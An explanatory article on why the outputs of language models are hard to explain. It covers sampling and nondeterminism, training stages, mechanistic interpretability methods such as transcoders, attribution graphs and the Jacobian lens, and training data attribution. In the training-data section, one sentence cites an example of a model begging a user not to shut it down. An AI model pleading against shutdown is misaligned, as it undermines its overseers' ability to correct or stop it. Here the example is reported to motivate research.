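# Why the outputs of language and image models are hard to explain

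## How a model produces one word rather than another

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models, and related systems produce pictures. Explaining an output means giving the true reason why the model wrote this word, used this metaphor or drew this face. Researchers call the search for such reasons interpretability or explainability, and many use the terms interchangeably.

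Ordinary software usually behaves as it does because of a rule that a programmer wrote and another programmer can look up. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted. The developer can inspect every number and still often cannot say why a particular word appeared. *Explainability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that people cannot in general understand how a model predicts its next word.

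Researchers disagree about where to look for the reason a model produces one word rather than another. Some look in the computation, some in the training, and some in the model's own account of what it did. Others doubt that people could ever grasp the full reason. They all agree on the mechanical steps from prompt to word.

### From text to scores

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

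Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are numbers the model computes as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, but it uses only about 5.1 billion of them to process any one token, because a small routing step in each layer picks 4 of 128 blocks of neurons.

A neuron is a single computing unit. In its simplest form, it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for the current token. Neurons sit in layers, which pass information to one another through the residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) that the model keeps for each token of the text. The model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and keeps 2,880 numbers per token. At the start, the vector encodes little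 more than which token it belongs to. Every layer then changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" three places back. The feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, then works on each token's vector separately.

Each of these parts reads the vector, computes something and adds its result back in, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the arrangement. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one layer's work as an equation, which in words reads:

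> vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what attention adds + what the feed-forward part adds

Since every step is an addition, the final vector in a 36-layer model is the starting vector plus 72 contributions, and an analyst can print each of them. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more table of weights to produce a score, or logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary.

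### From scores to a word

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard form, in which exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x:

> probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose the text so far is "Time is a ..." and only three tokens could come next, with scores of 2.0 for "river", 1.0 for "thief" and 0.5 for "weaver".

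| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 7.39 | 63% | 84% |
| thief | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23% | 11% |
| weaver | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% | 4% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. The score for "river" is 1.0 higher than the score for "thief", which makes "river" 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and makes "river" 7.4 times as likely. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

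The model's part ends with these probabilities, and the software then uses a random draw to pick the word. It draws a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into one interval per word, each as long as that word's probability. At temperature 1, "river" has the interval from 0 to 0.63, "thief" from 0.63 to 0.86, and "weaver" the rest. A draw of 0.41 prints "river" and a draw of 0.70 prints "thief", with the same model, prompt and scores in both cases. At temperature 0.5, the interval for "river" extends to 0.84, so a draw of 0.70 prints "river" instead.

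Many systems also trim the list before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. In the example, setting k to 2 or p to 0.8 removes "weaver", leaving "river" with a 73 per cent chance and "thief" with 27 per cent.

Each sampled token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A passage that begins "Time is a thief" will tend to continue with stealing and loss, while one that begins "Time is a river" will tend to continue with flowing or carrying things away. An answer of 500 tokens involves 500 such draws, and an early one can change everything after it. Part of the reason the model produced "thief" may therefore be that the random number drawn was 0.70, which no study of the model's weights would reveal.

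### Why identical prompts can get different answers

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding. Even without the random draw, the same prompt often produces different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time.

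The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from runs that all said Queens and diverged later.

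Rounding can make a model produce a different word from the same prompt. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model sums very many products for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see. A difference in the last digit usually changes nothing, but it can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher.

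Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a case in which a model's most likely next token changed between runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format. The variation on those problems disappeared in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits.

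Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines called that account incomplete, because a single matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same bits each time, even with parallel threads. The better evidence is that all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical when Thinking Machines used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Those routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

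Engineers have since begun to fix this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its model, describes routines of this kind for both training and use, with what it calls negligible overhead. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models, now offer similar modes, as *Detent* (2026) notes. Without them, a prompt's output can still depend on the size of the batch it runs in. In a small check reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for one prompt in a batch of 8 diverged at token 58 from the output when the prompt ran alone, though the outputs in batches of 32 and 128 matched it. One prompt is too few to show how often this happens.

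Repeatable output helps research because if someone changes one thing and the answer differs, they know the change caused it. But getting the same answer 1,000 times doesn't explain why the model produces it.

### How training sets the weights

The scores come from the weights, and the weights come from training. A new model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in a stretch of existing text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of repetitions in the trillions. In the invented example, suppose the training text reads "Time is a thief". With the usual measure of error, the algorithm pushes the score of "thief" up with a strength of 0.77, the gap between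 its probability and 1. It pushes "river" and "weaver" down with strengths of 0.63 and 0.14, the probabilities the model gave them. It then works these pushes back through the layers to adjust the weights. No person decides which weights change or what any of them should represent. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text, then trained on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering.

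A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning changes that by training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token, as in pretraining. Developers often add preference tuning, in which each example has a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the other. Tone, length and format largely take shape at this stage. A developer who wants brief answers can supply brief ones as the chosen responses, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing out its reasoning first.

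In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying an example answer. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained on people's preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a sum is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, describes a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that uses them to update the weights. The reward usually applies to a whole attempt, so a turn of phrase that happened to occur in successful attempts can become more likely along with whatever earned the score. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-120b has a "personality" similar to that of the models in ChatGPT because similar reinforcement learning shaped them all, but it cites no experiment to support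 this.

The later stages of training are shorter than pretraining. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and the later stages took about 9. Ettinger and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to make an improved version. For any given word a model produces, it is an open question how much the choice comes from pretraining and how much from the later stages.

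### Three questions in "why this word?"

A person who asks why the model wrote "thief" may want to know how the input, the model's internal parts or its training data influenced the choice. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities study these three influences, each with its own vocabulary.

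One way to explain the word is to identify what in the prompt and the random draw led to it. If the conversation had earlier mentioned a burglary, a researcher could delete that sentence, run the model again and see how far the probability of "thief" falls. A log of the random draws would show which number was drawn. The explanation might then be that mentioning the burglary raised the probability from 9 per cent to 23 per cent, and the number drawn was 0.70 (the figures are again invented). That is enough for many users, but it doesn't explain how, inside the model, a mention of a burglary affects a sentence about time.

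Another question is what computation produced the word. To answer it, researchers look inside the model for the neurons, attention steps or layers that raised the score of "thief", and the order in which they did so. The basic method is again to change something, such as switching off a neuron or overwriting an activation with its value from a different prompt, and see whether the score changes. A good answer would trace a route from "burglary" through some internal representation of theft to the final score. It would hold for the model as it is now, but would not explain how the route came to exist.

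The remaining question is what in training made the model compute this way. The cause may be thousands of documents containing the proverb that time is a thief, or a handful of fine-tuning examples that rewarded gloomy metaphors. The direct test is to remove some of the training data, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. Zhang and colleagues note that the main limitation of this method is the computation needed to retrain for every removal. Most work in the area uses approximations that require less computation.

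All three lines of work, in their analysis, rely on much the same mathematics: perturbing something, following gradients (the rate at which the output changes as something else changes) or fitting a simple model to a complicated one. But an answer to one question does not necessarily answer another. For example, Thinking Machines explained why 8 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" while the other 992 phrased it differently. Two continuations had nearly equal scores, and rounding changed which one scored higher. That explanation is complete and well tested, but it does not identify which activations carried the fact that Feynman came from New York, or which documents made the two phrasings score so closely. People who disagree about whether anyone can explain a model's output are often asking different questions.

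### What the visible numbers leave out

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a generative system summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it "chooses certain words over others". He compared building these systems to growing a plant, because developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but do not design the mechanisms behind the model's thinking that emerge from them.

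Developers know in general how a model picks words, down to the formula, but not why it picks a particular word in a particular case. Amodei compared this to snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. He has a stake in the matter, since Anthropic invests in interpretability research and his essay urges others to do the same. He bet that reliable diagnosis of problems inside models would arrive within five to ten years. Quanta Magazine, drawing on researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind, describes the same difficulty. It compares a model's recorded numbers to a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and reports that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". They are of little help even in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

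For each token that gpt-oss-120b processes, the residual stream holds 2,880 numbers after each of 36 layers, or 103,680 in all, not counting the activations of individual neurons. A researcher can record every one of them for "Time is a ..." and repeat the calculation to the last digit. Suppose that one of them, halfway through the model, is 3.2. The researcher can trace the arithmetic that produced it and its effect on the score of "thief", but can't tell from the record whether it has to do with theft, proverbs, the grammar of the word "a" or some mixture that has no name in English. The model was trained only to predict well, and nothing in training required any single internal number to stand for one thing. Many researchers suspect that the numbers commonly stand for several things at once, a hypothesis called superposition.

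Secrecy is part of the difficulty with commercial models, whose users see only the text. But Olmo 3 is still hard to explain even though nothing about it is secret. The Allen Institute for AI released its weights, training data, code and intermediate copies of the model from every stage. Ettinger and colleagues present this as a way to trace a model's reasoning back to the data it came from. Anyone with enough computing power can check every number that went into the choice of a word, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean.

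## The view that the reason can be read from the computation

Some researchers believe that people can learn what a model's numbers mean, and can then read the reason for a word from the computation that produced it. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability, and Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic have done much of its best-known work. They look for patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, and trace how those patterns influence one another as the model produces an output.

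*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to biology, which made progress once the microscope let people see cells. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features, the patterns in the activations that stand for something, could play the role in language models that cells play in biology, though they admit that nobody has yet defined a feature precisely.

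Explanations of this kind can be tested by changing the model's features. Suppose a researcher claims that a model wrote "Time is a thief" because an earlier mention of a burglary activated a feature for theft. Suppressing that feature should then make "thief" less likely, and activating a feature for cloth in its place should make "weaver" more likely. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

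### Why one number rarely has one meaning

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers dispute how well this explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, describes large models.

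A small example shows how the storage could work. Suppose a model keeps only two numbers per token but needs to track three features: theft, water and cloth. Two numbers fix a point on a flat sheet, so each feature can have its own direction on that sheet. Two directions at right angles would never affect each other, but there is no room for a third. The model can instead space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

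> theft = (1, 0)   water = (−0.5, 0.87)   cloth = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, the model multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's two coordinates and adds the results. If only theft is present, the model stores (1, 0), and the reading for theft is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for water is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for cloth is also −0.5, although neither is present. Researchers call these unwanted readings interference. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero removes the interference and leaves the reading for theft at 1.

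| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for theft, water, cloth | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| theft and water | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works well when one feature is present at a time. When two are present, the threshold still gives the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present on 1 per cent of tokens, two or more coincide on only about one token in 3,400. If each is independently present on half of tokens, two or more coincide on half of them.

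Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented data. When the features were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions for five features stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. Most features that a language model has to represent are rare, since few tokens have anything to do with burglary, for example. Real models also have many more dimensions. The vector that gpt-oss-120b keeps for each token has 2,880, and in a space that size a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles, so any two of them interfere much less than in the example.

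If models store features this way, that explains why a record of activations is so hard to read. In the example, a first number of −0.5 could mean water or cloth, and 0.5 could mean theft mixed with either. The meaning is in the direction of the whole vector, which depends on all its numbers together.

### Recovering the features

Researchers recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. One half of it, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both halves to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

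> loss = (distance between the original and the rebuilt vector)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. The vector (1, 0) equals theft at strength 1, but it also equals theft at 2 plus water at 1 plus cloth at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for theft alone and 0.4 for the other description, so training favours the simpler one.

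The penalty also makes the rebuilt vector slightly wrong. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when theft is set to 0.95 instead of 1, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. A larger λ gives shorter, more readable lists but a less accurate copy of what the model computed.

No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. After training, people read the passages in which a feature is most active and label it, for example "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *it*". The label describes what the feature responds to, which isn't enough to establish how the model uses it.

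It is also hard to see how one such feature causes another. Each feature is spread across many neurons, each with its own threshold, so the path between two features has too many steps to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described this problem in 2024 and proposed a different second network, the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a set of activations, while a transcoder takes the same input as a layer's feed-forward part and learns to produce the same output through a few readable features.

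### Tracing one word

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to build attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that led to one output on one prompt. They first trained a transcoder in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The loss was again a reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

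The replacement is a rough copy. When features replaced the neurons in a smaller research model with 18 layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy in two ways for the prompt they are studying. They add error terms, which supply exactly what the features failed to reproduce. They also record how strongly each token drew on each earlier token through attention, and hold those amounts fixed. With both corrections, the copy gives the same scores as the original on that prompt.

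Fixing attention has another benefit. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution is a simple product:

> contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the link between the two

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and is linked, with a weight of 0.6, to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Multiplying the two gives the "Texas" feature's contribution to the "Austin" feature, which is 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total is 2.1, and "Texas" accounts for 57 per cent of it. The researcher can then go back a step and ask what activated "Texas".

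A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so researchers then prune it. An algorithm estimates how much each feature influences the final word through all possible paths and removes the least influential features. The usual settings cut the number of features about tenfold and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so researchers sort similar features into groups by hand.

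The finished graph describes the corrected copy, which might compute the same word differently from the original model. Researchers therefore suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Austin and a starving rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The graph contained both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route through a group of Texas features.

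The interventions supported the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named the capital of some other state. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, the researchers turned off the Texas features and turned on California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features would not have had this effect.

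In another case, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write most of the line and then find a rhyme at the end, since a language model produces one token at a time.

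When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the same features at any other token had no effect. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. A line about moonlight that had ended with "peaceful night" now ended with a meadow's "verdant green". The whole line changed to suit its new ending, so the intervention had done more than make the model likelier to produce "green" at the last moment.

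The rhyme features also helped explain words in the middle of the line. The graph for "like" showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, which promoted "like". The model therefore produced "like" partly because of "rabbit", a word that had not yet appeared in the text and came three tokens later. A reader could have guessed this from the poem but could not have confirmed it.

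The method has also revealed mechanisms that few people would have guessed. To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out its last digit, then combined them. One feature in the second group responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in an academic reference, where the model was predicting the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. This required adding the volume number to a founding date, which gave a sum ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This suggests that the label captured the feature's general role in addition rather than just describing a few sums.

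### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from those successes and call them a biased sample. Even in a successful case, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their transcoder lacked the relevant features.

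Some of the missing computation is in the error terms. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, even with 30 million features. An error term has no label and no incoming links, so an important path that leads back to one can't be traced further. Adding the terms makes the copy's output match the original model's and shows how much of the computation is unexplained, but doesn't explain it.

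A more basic gap is that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. One study used prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in all three languages, which is good evidence that the three share a mechanism. But the step in which "opposite" turns "small" into "large" seems to work mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to, so the graph doesn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues describe this step as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

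The copy can also respond differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both, the effects one layer later pointed in broadly similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers. However, a graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with what happened when the researchers removed the first feature from the original model. These estimates can therefore suggest what to test, but researchers still need to run the tests.

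*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a reason for some of these differences. It uses a toy network of logical operations whose true workings are known. A transcoder that can write to many later layers sometimes represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Its output was correct, but its description left out the real path. The sparsity penalty encouraged this because a shorter description has a lower penalty. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models. The Dallas result is less exposed to this problem than a graph alone would be, because it rests on an experiment in which changing the intermediate state also changed the capital the model named.

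Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but they can apply the method to open models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire chose it because other researchers had partly explained in 2023 how the model does this. They had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

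Goodfire's transcoder found readable features that promote large numbers, but some of them favoured much the same years whatever the starting year, so one could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. The replication supports the claim that transcoders find relevant features, but it also shows that the resulting account can differ from one based on studying the neurons directly. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire have since worked together to replicate and extend the method. A free program, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build and test such graphs for models that have trained transcoders.

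### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the vector at any layer into a ranked list of words. Researchers can use it to read some of a model's intermediate steps without training a transcoder.

It builds on an older shortcut called the logit lens. A model normally uses a table of weights to turn its final vector into scores. The logit lens applies that table to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. This often works in late layers, but earlier layers represent information differently, so the result there is mostly gibberish.

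The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the vector. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If one entry is 0.4, then raising a certain number at the middle layer by 0.01 raises a certain number in the final vector by about 0.004. For vectors of 2,880 numbers, the table would have about 8.3 million entries. The researchers computed such tables for 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text and took the average:

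> J for a layer = average of (change in the final vector ÷ change in the vector at that layer)

The average covers the 1,000 prompts, every token position within them, and the effects on the current token and every later one. To read a particular vector h from that layer, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale it and apply the model's usual table of word scores:

> word probabilities = softmax(table of word scores × rescaled(J × h))

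Averaging over many prompts separates a pattern's general effect on what the model is likely to write from its effect in one sentence. A pattern for spiders might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a description of a garden. These particular uses tend to average out, leaving mainly the pattern's tendency to make the model write "spider". The list therefore contains words that the pattern generally makes more likely, whether or not the model ever writes them.

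The researchers worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top entry on the list was "orange" across a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, the top entry was first 21, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49.

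The lists are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, the median number of words active at a time is about 25. The researchers call this small set of active patterns a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a little of its information available to many processes at once.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word on the list might reflect a step that the model used, or might be a by-product. To find out which, the researchers measure how strongly the vector points in the directions of two words, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared on the list but in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the answer became "6".

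They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same type. The model's top answer changed to fit the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, as expected if the model uses the animal to work out the number. This suggests that the swap did not insert the answer directly, as it would have if the pattern for "ant" contained a little of the pattern for "6".

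A further test compared the patterns that can be read with the lens to everything else the model stores about a concept. For each intermediate step in 90 questions, the researchers built a fuller pattern without using the lens, then split it into a part readable with the lens and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern by a statistical measure of size, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

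The results were weaker when one swap had to change the answers to many different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded in 76, or 40 per cent. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept had been only faintly present.

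The lens has also provided further evidence that models plan rhymes, in a newer model and by a different method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight" at the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's next line, and the model went on to write about "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

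Much of a model's ordinary writing, however, does not depend on the words that the lens finds. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the lens's list. When researchers replaced it with "French", the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been on the list for both tasks but was part of the reason only for the answer about the author, so the list does not explain why the model wrote Spanish words when continuing the passage.

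The researchers also removed the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a band of layers. The model could still classify sentences and extract facts from a text, and most of its next-token predictions on ordinary documents stayed the same. With the widest band, the model failed almost all the questions with an unstated step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with nothing removed. The lens may therefore be more useful for explaining a line of verse than why a verb is in the past tense.

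The basic version of the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. An idea that needs a phrase, such as "time as something that steals", may appear as scattered related words or not at all. The researchers suggest that this could be why swapping number words so often failed, since the model's pattern for a small number may not match its pattern for the word. They describe extensions for longer phrases. A separate technique, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in whole sentences.

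Anthropic released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models. Within a week, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. The older logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. On this one prompt, then, the Jacobian lens found an unstated concept in another company's model, and did so at an earlier layer than the logit lens. The result does not show that Gemma uses the concept to reach its answer, which would require a swap like the one from "spider" to "ant".

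## The view that the reason lies in training

An attribution graph may show that a feature for theft raised the score of "thief", but not why the model has that feature or why the feature promotes that word. Other researchers look for the reason in training. On this view, a model writes "Time is a thief" because certain training examples adjusted its weights in a way that made those words likely. Explaining the output then means finding those examples, which researchers call training data attribution.

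Tracing an output to training data is appealing partly because it could show which of several explanations is right. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that begs a user not to shut it down. The model might be splicing together passages from its training text, or combining what it has learned in a new way, and the plea alone doesn't show which. Developers can also act on what they find, by adding or dropping documents the next time they train a model.

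### Retraining without an example

The standard definition of an example's effect is a comparison between two models:

> effect of an example = score of the output after training with it − score after training without it

Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the documents, so a fair comparison between training setups averages over several runs of each. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing a whole mixture of documents are different experiments, and that a result from one does not establish what the others would show. It also distinguishes documents that shaped an output from documents that merely support it. A web page that correctly gives Feynman's birthplace supports the model's answer even if the model never trained on that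 page.

Running the comparison for every document would take far too long. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took 47 days. At 47 days a run, retraining without each of the 3.2 billion documents in turn would take about 400 million years on the same machines.

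Testing documents one at a time could mislead even with unlimited computing power. If 5,000 documents contain the proverb that time is a thief, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model still learns it from the other 4,999. Each document would get a score near zero, although together they might be the whole reason for the output. Testing groups of documents avoids this, but there are far more possible groups than documents.

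### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It asks how the finished model would change if one example counted for slightly more in training:

> influence = − (gradient of the output's score) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the example's loss)

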